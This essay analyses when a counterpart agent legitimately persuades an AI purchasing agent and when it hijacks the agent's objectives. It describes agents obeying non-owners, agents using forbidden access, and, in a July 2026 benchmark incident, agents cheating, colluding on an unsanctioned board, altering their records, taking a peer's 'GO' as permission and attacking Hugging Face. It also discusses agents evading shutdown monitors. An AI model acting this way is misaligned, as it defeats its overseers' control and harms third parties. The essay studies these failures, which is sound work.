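Suppose the buyer's agent now counts repairability as worth £60 a machine. B is still the worse buy by £40 under the agent's old ends, but it is the better buy by £20 under the new ones. Almost every change of ends looks like a mistake if we judge it by the old ends, but if we judge it by the new ones, a counterpart can justify any change by succeeding in making it.

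People face the same problem in large decisions about their own lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew discusses someone who is indifferent to having children but may know that adopting a child would make them a devoted parent. Pettigrew suggests that they should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, and decide for the whole group. The future selves count because they will live with the decision, and the past selves may count because they made sacrifices. Pettigrew leaves open how much weight each should get.

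That gap matters when a counterpart does the persuading. If the agent's new ends get a weight of w and its old ends get the rest, B is the better choice when 20w exceeds 40(1 − w), so w must be above two thirds. But if the seller's agent persuades it that repairability is worth £200, B is better by £160 on the new ends, and w need only exceed one fifth. A counterpart could therefore overcome a low weight by persuading its target to value the new end much more highly. Pettigrew's reasons for counting future selves are also weaker here, because the agent won't have to live with the laptops.

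*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the problem mathematically for AI systems that can influence the people they serve. It represents each state of a person's mind by a reward function, which scores the AI system's actions. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob doesn't want it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is positive from the third exposure onward. If only Bob's final preferences count, even one exposure is worthwhile.

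Judging by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that did so would keep him that way, and would convert him back if he ever lost interest. Initial preferences can also be a poor guide to someone's happiness. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

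One could try to avoid choosing between old and new preferences by appealing to idealised ones, such as what someone would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide which preferences are ideal. Ammann doubts that each person has a single idealised self. It is even less clear what an idealised purchasing agent would want, unless we mean what its principal would want on reflection.

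Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing. Under one of the cautious standards, a way of acting is acceptable only if it ranks at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this standard. A similar rule for the buyer's agent would lead back to the third view. If the agent was already making the best choice by its old ends, the rule would exclude any new end that leads it to make a worse choice by those old ends.

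They also note that changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the same influence seem desirable. If Bob comes to love a demanding course of study instead of conspiracy theories, we may want the system to persist. This favours Ammann's approach of judging the process. People with different ends can often agree that drugging someone isn't an argument, even when they can't agree on whether jazz is worth loving. But a fair process can still lead to a bad end, and its fairness doesn't settle whether the agent was entitled to change its ends.

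### The fraudulent order

The fourth view is most attractive when the original task is wrong. Suppose the buyer's agent is ordering 100 laptops on credit. The seller's agent sends it documents indicating that the buyer has already ordered from five other suppliers under different names, resold the goods and paid nobody. The buyer's agent checks the documents and confirms they are genuine. The seller's agent then asks for the buyer's bank records and customer list, so that the suppliers can recover their money.

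If the agent cares only about cost, the evidence gives it no reason to stop, because its formula favors laptops that its principal never pays for. A defender of the third view will reply that the agent should have had a rule against fraud from the start. The evidence would then change only a belief, and the agent would decline the order without acquiring a new end. This reply works well for fraud, which any sensible developer can anticipate, but less well for wrongs that nobody thought to prohibit. In those cases, an agent that can't respond to arguments about its ends will carry on.

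The documents show that the agent shouldn't place the order, but they don't show that it should work for the seller or hand over private records to a company with a financial interest in getting them. A solicitor who discovers that a client is using them to commit fraud should stop helping, but the discovery doesn't entitle them to join the other side's legal team. If agents changed sides whenever they saw proof of wrongdoing, forging such proof would also be an effective way to hijack them. If an agent only declines to continue, a forgery can block or delay an order, which might help a rival but does much less damage.

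Critics of the fourth view can add that a delegate has no standing to choose new ends for its principal, because the principal has authority over the mandate. Daniel spent his own evenings on jazz, whereas the buyer's agent spends someone else's money. Even a good argument about waste doesn't entitle the agent to spend that money on a cause its principal hasn't chosen. A defender can correctly answer that nobody has the authority to order a fraud, so the agent needs no permission to refuse, but this only justifies refusing. The principal's misuse of its money and files doesn't give the agent the right to decide what to do with them.

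This leaves a narrower version of the view, in which a good argument can lead an agent to give up an end but not to pursue a new one on its principal's behalf. An agent persuaded by the argument about waste could raise it with its principal, and could decline the job if the matter were serious enough, but it shouldn't order B on its own initiative. Some actions are harder to classify. Warning the other five suppliers would go further than declining, though the agent would not be adopting the seller's goal of recovering the money. Whether it should warn them depends on how much harm that would prevent and how sure it can be of the evidence. If the documents turn out to be forged, the agent can still place an order it declined, but it can't take back bank records it has sent out.

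## The view that the principal's endorsement decides

If an agent should take a good argument about waste to its principal before acting on it, the principal's answer seems to matter more than the argument. On the fifth view, a change to an agent's objective is legitimate if the principal endorses it and hijacking if the principal doesn't, whether the counterpart brought it about with proof, rhetoric or a bare request.

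The strongest reason for this view is that an agent's objective belongs to its principal. A purchasing agent has no use for laptops itself. It looks for cheap ones because its principal asked it to, and the principal pays for them. Similarly, if a neighbour leaves you their car keys, you can't agree on their behalf to lend the car to a stranger, however convincing you find the stranger's reason for borrowing it.

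The view also explains why the same request can be harmless in one deal and damaging in another. Message 6 is a request for the buyer's agent to aim for the best deal for both sides. The buyer may want that if it belongs to the same group of companies as the seller, but probably doesn't if the two are unrelated. The agent's reasoning could be identical in both cases.

### Authority in the law of agency

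The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as company buyers and solicitors, and in common-law countries it starts from a similar idea. An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. This leaves some room for common sense, so an employee told to equip an office can usually order the power cables too. But only the firm can enlarge the job, and neither a supplier's request nor the employee's false claim to a power changes that.

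A principal sometimes has to honour a deal it never authorised. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the law holds a principal to a contract if its words or conduct lead a seller reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. The doctrine protects sellers who couldn't have known about a private limit, so it doesn't help a seller who knows that the agent is exceeding its instructions. Being bound by the contract also doesn't show that the agent did its job. A buyer might have to pay for 100 model Bs and still have good reason to complain about how its agent came to order them.

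Message 6 also conflicts with the duty of loyalty, because an agent normally needs its principal's consent before it can serve the other side of a deal. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, but the approval generally counts only if the principal knew the important facts.

AI agents aren't legal persons, so courts may not apply these rules to them directly. The parallel is still useful because disputes over human agents have already raised many of the problems defenders of the fifth view have to solve.

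### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both developers treat a counterpart's instructions as information and not orders, a rule older than most of today's agents. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes the rule from the spec's first version, which ranked the platform above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tools.

Anthropic says Claude should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous in return, but may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that is supposedly from the operator, Claude should normally trust that text only as much as it trusts the user. It can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious, such as not to swear, because it would follow those from the user anyway. By this standard, the seller's agent gains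 no authority by claiming it in message 4.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk, along with the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or developers. Under the new version, models should also follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That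 is sensible, but giving a model more room for judgement also gives counterparts more to argue about.

The firmest rules are meant to hold against any argument. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it makes exceptions for what it calls hard constraints, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Claude should keep to these even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. It should also refrain from undermining human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. One of Anthropic's reasons is that people have an incentive to manipulate a model without firm commitments. The drawback is that Claude will also refuse when the argument is right, and Anthropic acknowledges that rigid rules can work badly in unanticipated situations. In OpenAI's scheme, rules at the highest level can come only from the Model Spec itself, so a counterpart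 has no authority to grant an exception to one.

None of these limits applies to an order for laptops, and in ordinary business both developers rely on the model to work out what its principals want.

The models don't always follow the rules they do have. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its current models don't fully reflect the Model Spec. On a test suite covering everything from tone to the chain of command, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These are overall figures, so a model could score well while handling counterparts badly.

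### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues give vivid evidence of how this can go wrong. In February 2026 they set up six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents, often as people with no authority over them.

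In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, her colleague Chris's agent, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed. Natalie told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then disabled its own email client without reliably checking whether the secret was gone.

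Ash was careful, in a sense. It warned that the step was drastic and asked for confirmation before taking it, but it asked Natalie, and the account was Chris's. An agent can be careful about getting approval and still get it from someone who has no right to give it. The agents were also used to consulting their owners. Shapira and colleagues were surprised at how readily they asked their human operators for detailed instructions, even when the operators had told them to work on their own.

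They also found that agents obeyed other non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, fell for false identities and spread unsafe practices to one another. The researchers set out to show that such failures could happen and did not measure how often they do. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, which the software's developers advise against. Newer models may well do better. Humans misled the agents in this study, but a counterpart agent could have sent the same messages.

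The setup is particularly awkward for the endorsement view because the agents could edit the files that held their operating instructions. A conversation with a stranger could therefore change what an agent later read as its owner's wishes. An owner who wants to rely on endorsement should keep the record of it somewhere the agent can read but can't edit.

### A message that gives no order

Suppose a buyer's agent follows the rule about information perfectly. Message 6 is a request, so the agent notes that the seller would like it to consider both sides, and keeps minimising its principal's costs. Message 3, the argument about repairability, contains no request. The agent treats it as information, finds it plausible, and orders B without ever having obeyed the seller.

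Almost any instruction can be reworded as a claim. "Order B" is an instruction, but "a sensible buyer in your principal's position would order B" is a claim about buyers. A filter that removed every instruction from a counterpart's messages would remove the first sentence and leave the second. Blocking all claims about buyers would also remove some that are true and useful.

The endorsement view therefore needs a further rule. One version is that an agent may use a counterpart's information to do its job, but not to change what the job is unless the principal approves. This is close to the third view, except that the principal can permit a change of ends. To apply the rule, we have to know what counts as approval.

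### Approval in advance, afterwards and in theory

Principals can endorse a change in advance by giving their agents discretion. An argument about repairability falls within the job if the buyer wrote "choose laptops that we can keep running for years", but not if it wrote "lowest total cost by this formula, and nothing else". For message 6 to fall within the job, the buyer would need to have said something like "we value this supplier, so look for deals that suit both of us". The agent would then be following an instruction it already had, and the seller's request would only be a reminder.

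A major advantage of advance approval is that the principal gives it before the counterpart says anything. But the principal has to foresee what will come up, and few people who buy laptops, for example, write down their views on repairability.

Approval afterwards avoids this problem, since the principal can look at what happened. Suppose the agent accepts message 3 and orders 100 model Bs at an extra cost of £4,000. The principal reads the report, remembers how much it spent on repairs last year, and gladly approves the order. The principal might also forgive an order prompted by message 6 if it decides that the supplier's goodwill is worth £4,000.

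But people often accept things afterwards that they would have refused beforehand. If returning a laptop costs £50, a principal with no interest in repairability will still keep the Bs, because otherwise it would spend £50 a machine to save £40. Its failure to object shows only that undoing the order is expensive. The principal also needs an honest report, and "I chose B because it is easier to repair" leaves out that the seller suggested this reason and that the agent had no other evidence for it.

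It is also strange to call the same change hijacking before the principal approves it and legitimate persuasion afterwards. One can reply that ratification settles who takes responsibility for the order and doesn't alter what the seller did. That seems right, but then later approval can excuse a change without showing that the counterpart acted properly in causing it.

The third kind of endorsement is hypothetical, meaning that the principal would approve if fully informed. Whether it would approve of message 3 depends on facts about the office, such as whether it employs its own repair technician. It would almost certainly not approve of message 6, because a fully informed buyer would see that it was paying £40 more for each laptop and getting nothing in return. It might well accept the discounted offer of B at £590, which leaves both sides better off.

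Hypothetical endorsement gives sensible answers, and people often rely on it. Anthropic uses a version of it to decide when users may depend on Claude: they may if they would endorse that dependence on reflection. But nobody can observe a hypothetical decision, so the agent has to predict it, and it does so after reading the counterpart's arguments. If message 3 has convinced the agent that repairability matters, the agent will probably also believe that its principal would agree. Another problem is that somebody has to choose what the imagined principal knows and values.

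According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new rules allow a model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked information and to help the user think about it, but not to treat its prediction of the user's decision as the user's actual decision. Under these rules, the buyer's agent could ask its principal about repairable laptops because it predicts the principal would want them, but it couldn't place the order based on that prediction.

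That may be too strict for small things. An agent that predicts its principal would want a £6 cable with a laptop should buy one. Hypothetical endorsement is enough when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and when the counterpart who proposed the idea has little to gain from it.

### When the principal's approval is hard to get or hard to trust

A counterpart can also shape the endorsement itself. Suppose the seller's agent sends the three worst of its ten reports on A, and the buyer's agent forwards them to its principal with the question "Shall I order B?" The principal works out that A fails about 21% of the time and says yes. The right person has given actual approval in advance, but the seller's agent produced that approval by choosing which reports to send.

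Defenders of this view can reply that approval must be informed, as ratification must be in law. The buyer's agent should tell its principal who supplied the reports, what B would cost under the old estimate and what evidence may be missing. It could also look for an independent test before asking. This would stop many tricks, but we would still need the standards for evidence and influence that the first two views tried to supply to decide whether the seller informed the principal or manipulated it. The endorsement view moves the question from the agent to the principal without answering it. That is still some progress, since the principal is deciding about its own money and may know things about the office that the agent doesn't.

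Vague mandates cause a different problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, the instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. If an owner has this much trouble with email, "get us some decent laptops" won't settle whether the agent should consider repairability. Depending on how broadly the agent reads the instruction, the principal has endorsed nearly anything in advance or hardly anything. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the most plausible interpretation, without making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous.

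It would help to add a rule that stops a counterpart from filling a gap in the mandate to its own advantage. The buyer's agent could instead check the office's earlier orders or its repair budget. If those show that the principal cares about repairability, the agent can rely on them, and the seller deserves some credit for pointing the agent toward it.

An agent often has several principals. Anthropic generally gives itself the most trust, then operators, then users, but this isn't a strict ranking. Operators can restrict what users may ask for, but users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. In an office, the finance director may care only about cost, while the IT manager, who has to fix the machines, would pay more for B. A seller who fails to persuade one can try the other. The principals therefore need to decide who controls what. For example, the finance director might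 set the budget and leave the choice of model to the IT manager.

The company that provides the agent may have interests too. A shopping platform, for example, might earn more when its customers' agents buy B. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to aiming its models' responses at the user's benefit, not at revenue. Without such a commitment, someone with more authority than the buyer could endorse the change.

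An outsider's idea can also gain a principal's authority when agents direct other agents. If one copy of Claude gives tasks to several others, it acts as an operator or user for them, so they have reason to follow its instructions. Suppose the seller persuades the copy in charge to look for repairable machines. Its instructions to the others then carry a principal's authority, and they may obey without ever seeing the seller's argument. In the law of agency, agents can't pass on more authority than they have. An AI system could follow the same rule if each instruction carried a record of the human decision behind it.

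Asking the principal takes time. A question that takes £4 of a manager's time is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss exceeds £4. That easily justifies a question about a £4,000 difference and rules one out for the £6 cable. Hundreds of questions a day would also teach the manager to click "yes" without reading, and a counterpart that knew this could hide an important change among trivial ones.

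Advance approval with limits takes less of the principal's time. The buyer might let its agent spend up to £30 extra per laptop on other qualities without asking. B costs £40 more, so the agent would have to ask about it. The limit caps the loss, but a seller who discovered it could cut B's price by £10, send message 3, and win the order without the principal hearing about it. On 100 laptops, the buyer would pay £3,000 extra. Random checks on orders just below the limit would help.

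Finally, a principal may reject a fact that is true and relevant. Suppose a manager has always bought A and refuses to hear anything against it. The seller sends message 1, with a test large enough that B comes out £20 cheaper. The manager wouldn't endorse any change based on the test. If endorsement decides everything, message 1 is hijacking, even though the other views treat it as the clearest case of legitimate persuasion.

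A defender can avoid this by separating what the agent believes from what it does. The manager has authority over what the agent orders, but not over what it believes about A's failure rate. The agent should accept the test result, tell the manager about it, and buy A if the manager still insists. Anthropic takes a similar line when it asks Claude to voice its concerns about a user's approach and then respect the user's wishes. This is a good reply, but it limits endorsement to settling which objective an agent should serve, and something else has to settle what the agent should believe. Endorsement also doesn't make every order acceptable. If the test had shown that A's batteries caught fire, the manager's insistence wouldn't be enough, because a fire could hurt other people.

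### Changes through a designated channel

Endorsement is useful only if the agent accepts the principal's decision, and an agent may have an incentive not to. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps pursuing it. If a buyer's agent has been hijacked into helping the seller, for example, the buyer's ability to change its goal back is an obstacle to helping the seller.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to remove this incentive. It calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the agent could be certain of keeping its goal through any change sent by a designated channel. In the main example, an agent moves across a grid towards a target. It must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the agent can refuse, it goes straight to the target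 and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse at no cost, and then to reward it as though it had refused even when it accepts:

new reward = value of the action under the old goal if the agent refuses changes + a small bonus for accepting them

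The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, so it gains nothing from still having the same goal later. Suppose reaching the target directly has a value of 10, the detour reduces that value by 1, the risk of shutdown lowers the value of the direct route to 6, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the old goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
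| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best under the old goal by refusing requests, and under the new one by going straight to the target and accepting any request that comes. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal, under certain assumptions, and that it does not reduce performance before the first request arrives. In an experiment with language models, writing a version of the method into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

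For a purchasing agent, the designated channel might be the company's ordering system, which requires the manager's login. If the seller's argument about repairability was good, the agent would pass it to the manager, who could change the goal in the ordering system. Hudson says a principal might change its mind because of new information from an AI system, so this arrangement doesn't stop principals from learning through their agents.

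The channel has to establish both who sent a change and whether that person may make it. A message may really come from the warehouse manager, who has no say over laptops. Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, keep these two facts separate in a simulation of how teams of agents respond to new objectives. Their forged notices lacked both a verified origin and permission, however, so their tests don't show whether agents can tell the two apart. In one example, an authorised update switches agents from repairing a water network to delivering bottled water, while a ban on using a protected route stays in force. A misleading message then claims that the route is now open. The agents should accept the new task but reject the claim about the route, since approval of a new task doesn't cancel the old limits.

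Kim and colleagues also distinguish acknowledging a change from adopting it. In the same example, one agent replies "Understood" but keeps repairing, and another is offline and never hears of the update. They tested a safeguard that made a language model pass on pending notices before continuing its own work. The team finished the task in four out of four new settings with the safeguard, compared with one out of four without it. The test was very small, with locally run models and two scripted teammates, but the problem it addresses is general. For example, a principal's refusal to pay for repairability has no effect on a research agent that never receives it.

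Hudson's method gives an agent no reason to resist its principal's changes. Whether the agent resists a counterpart's changes is a separate question, and message 3 is the hardest case because the agent may not recognize it as a change. If the buyer's agent comes to believe that its principal wanted repairable laptops all along, it will see its goal as unchanged and have nothing to send through the channel. The principal could require the agent to report whenever a counterpart's message affects how it reads its instructions, but this would help only if the agent noticed the effect.

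## Cases on which the views disagree

The table gives each view's verdict on the six messages. "Yes" means that the view would count a switch to B as legitimate persuasion.

| Message | Any rational response | How the influence works | Beliefs but not ends | New ends by good argument | Principal's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the principal rejects it |
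| 2. Selected true evidence | If the agent allows for gaps | If the seller's role is clear | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| 3. Repairability | Only with evidence | If honestly argued | Only as a belief about the principal | If the argument is good | If the principal agrees |
| 4. Pressure and claimed authority | No | No | No, unless the agent believes the claim | No | Only if the authority is real |
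| 5. False failure rate | Only if well forged | No | Yes, as fraud and not hijacking | No | No |
| 6. Best deal for both | No | Not without the principal's consent | No | Not without an argument | If the principal agrees |

The views come closest to agreeing about message 1. They disagree most about message 3, where the answer depends on a different fact under each view. The disagreement about message 5 is partly about words, since nobody thinks the lie is acceptable. Message 2 gets different answers depending on whether only the buyer's agent matters, or also what the seller did or what the principal would say.

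These verdicts are fairly easy to reach because we know the buyer's exact objective. In real cases, we usually have to infer the objective from what the agent did and wrote.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw in their program gave no access to the flag. On 8 July, one of these agents found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and asked for ideas. Other agents found the request and began to reply.

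*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was unrelated to their instructions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

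The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, and they made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered parts of their own records. The counts are therefore approximate.

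OpenAI was the principal of every agent on the board. The agents were one another's counterparts, and none had authority over another. Each agent's delegated objective was to retrieve a flag through the flaw named in its task, and under its instructions it would fail if it used another route.

### What the agents were already inclined to do

Many of the agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they came across the board, so they didn't need a counterpart to lead them into it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces this partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of cheating and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents both became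 more common over the training runs behind the research model.

The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

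If an agent was already trying to get a passing score by any available means, its effective objective differed from its delegated objective before any counterpart could hijack it. A counterpart that showed it a better way to cheat gave it a new way to pursue the objective it already had. This doesn't excuse the cheating, but it puts more of the blame on training and less on persuasion.

### Sharing what worked

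Excluding files, more than half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were information, ideas or replies. Within an hour of the first request for help, one agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from published information. Another agent, which had extracted its own flag by breaking into its program, compared that flag with the calculated one and found that they matched.

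This exchange resembles message 1, because one agent made a claim and another checked it. Under most of the views, it would count as legitimate persuasion, because the agents who read it learned something true, had good reason to believe it, and could find it useful without changing their goals. Submitting a calculated flag would still have been cheating.

Agents next spread the false belief that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They concluded this after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags. An agent normally stopped running once it submitted, which made it hard for any of them to tell the others that this worked.

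The agents had a reasonable source and passed on what they had concluded from it, and nobody seems to have been lying. This was legitimate on the permissive view, and it is hard to fault on the view based on how influence works. But their conclusion was wrong, and it led to much of what followed. Agents set up large projects to deceive a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for information about the scorer.

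The endorsement view differs on some of the more innocent messages. A minority of agents helped each other find the intended solutions to their tasks. Their advice could be accurate and well argued, and an agent that used it was still trying to solve its task in the proper way. However, OpenAI was measuring what each agent could do alone, so it presumably wouldn't have approved of the help. If the delegated objective includes its limits, an agent could depart from it by accepting good advice.

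### Assignments and permission

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the board's main coordinator. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their work on to others, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

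OpenAI had given the coordinator no authority, but an assignment isn't necessarily an order. When many agents want the same thing, it helps to have someone divide the work so they don't duplicate it. Accepting an assignment because it looks like a good way to reach one's own goal passes Castelfranchi's goal filter and is acceptable under the third view. But if an agent accepts because it treats any assignment as binding, it is treating a counterpart as a principal.

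Both probably happened. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have interpreted some of the requests and assignments as instructions, and one researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings. But when an AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, it found a direct assignment or a division of labour among the reasons of only 25.

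OpenAI describes a clearer case of misplaced authority. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that it shouldn't, because its task covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and carried on.

This is very close to message 4. The second agent added time pressure and a permission it had no right to give, but no new fact about whether the action was allowed. The influence was illegitimate on the permissive view because there was no evidence to respond to, and on the endorsement view because OpenAI hadn't agreed. The third view gives a less certain answer. If the agent came to believe that someone with authority had approved, then its beliefs changed, but its ends may not have. If it knew that the permission came from a peer and went ahead anyway, it had either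 put the group's wishes above its instructions or been ready to continue all along. The words OpenAI quotes fit any of these explanations.

### Agents that gave up their chances

Some of the board's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking the risk for everyone else's benefit.

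The recruiters' main argument relied on the false belief about the scorer. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. A recruiter could tell such an agent that it had nothing to lose and that its experiment might save hundreds of others. The argument would have been sensible if the premise were true, but a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen.

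One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, repeating that it was poisoned and that the result would help hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the total benefit favoured going ahead. It seems to have decided to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. A third agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. Others told it to sacrifice itself at once, and it eventually agreed that its prospects might already be close to zero.

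Recruiters sometimes disclosed the risks. One volunteer could proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and another was warned that it might lose its remaining budget. The second volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Within minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat it. The warnings gave agents useful information about means, and agents became much more careful about such experiments.

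These decisions look like strong evidence that agents had taken on the group's ends, but a simple calculation shows why they may not be. Suppose an agent gives its own success a weight of 1 and each other agent's success a weight of w. It should volunteer if

w × (expected number of other agents helped) > its own chance of success

Suppose the experiment has a 10% chance of helping 100 agents, so that it helps ten on average, and let w be the weight an agent gives to another agent's success relative to its own. An agent that puts its own chance of success at 50% should volunteer only if w is more than 0.05. If it thinks it is poisoned and puts that chance at 1%, w needs to be only a little over 0.001. A recruiter can therefore win the agent over by changing only its beliefs, even if the agent cares almost a thousand times less about any other agent's success than about its own.

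An agent does have to care a little about the others to volunteer, since otherwise it would have no reason to, even if its own chance was zero. The research model may have acquired this concern from training in collaboration, or the agents may have acquired it on the board. On the third view, the recruiters acted legitimately in this respect if the agents already had the concern, and hijacked them if the recruiters created it.

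Someone who thinks agents may acquire new ends through argument could say that KAM1196A acted as we would want a thoughtful agent to. It noticed its reluctance and considered fairness and the benefits to others. But the benefit was that more agents would cheat successfully. An argument for a new end has to show that the end is worth having, and the recruiters said little about why OpenAI or anyone else should want this.

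Someone who judges influence by how it works would separate the recruiters' reasons from their pressure. The claim about saving hundreds was a reason, even if it was wrong. Repeating a demand to an agent that had asked for more time didn't give it a new reason, though reminding an agent of a promise may do so. Choosing agents that were low on budget could be fair, because they had less to lose, or it could be a way to find the easiest targets. KAM1196A's hesitation suggests that the pressure mattered, but the record doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

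Persuasion could also fail. The agent that first proposed gathering information about the scorer in this way prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission. Despite all its work for the board, it removed that version minutes before submitting to protect its own score. It had estimated that the risk to its task was over 10%, while the benefit would matter in less than 5% of cases.

### Why agents joined the attack

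The classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gives some idea of why they joined. An agent could have more than one reason, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
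| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most agents saw the attack as a way to get a passing score and that relatively few joined to help the group. But information about the scorer would have helped every agent on the board, so an agent could want it for itself, for the others or for both. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting and share it.

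Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones on the board were mostly there because they had been looking for ways to cheat, so the board might not have persuaded 90% of a different group.

Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents that then joined may have been responding reasonably to evidence that the attack worked, or they may have joined because they saw others joining. Only an experiment that varied the evidence and the peers' behaviour separately could show how much each contributed.

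Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its peers' behaviour was evidence that the attack could be done, but very weak evidence that OpenAI allowed it, because the peers were mostly copies of the same model and had no more information about OpenAI's wishes than this agent did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. If one copy misjudges what it may do, the others are likely to make the same mistake, so agreement among hundreds of them may be little better evidence than one copy's opinion. This agent's reasoning would therefore be unjustified even under the permissive view.

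### Agents that refused

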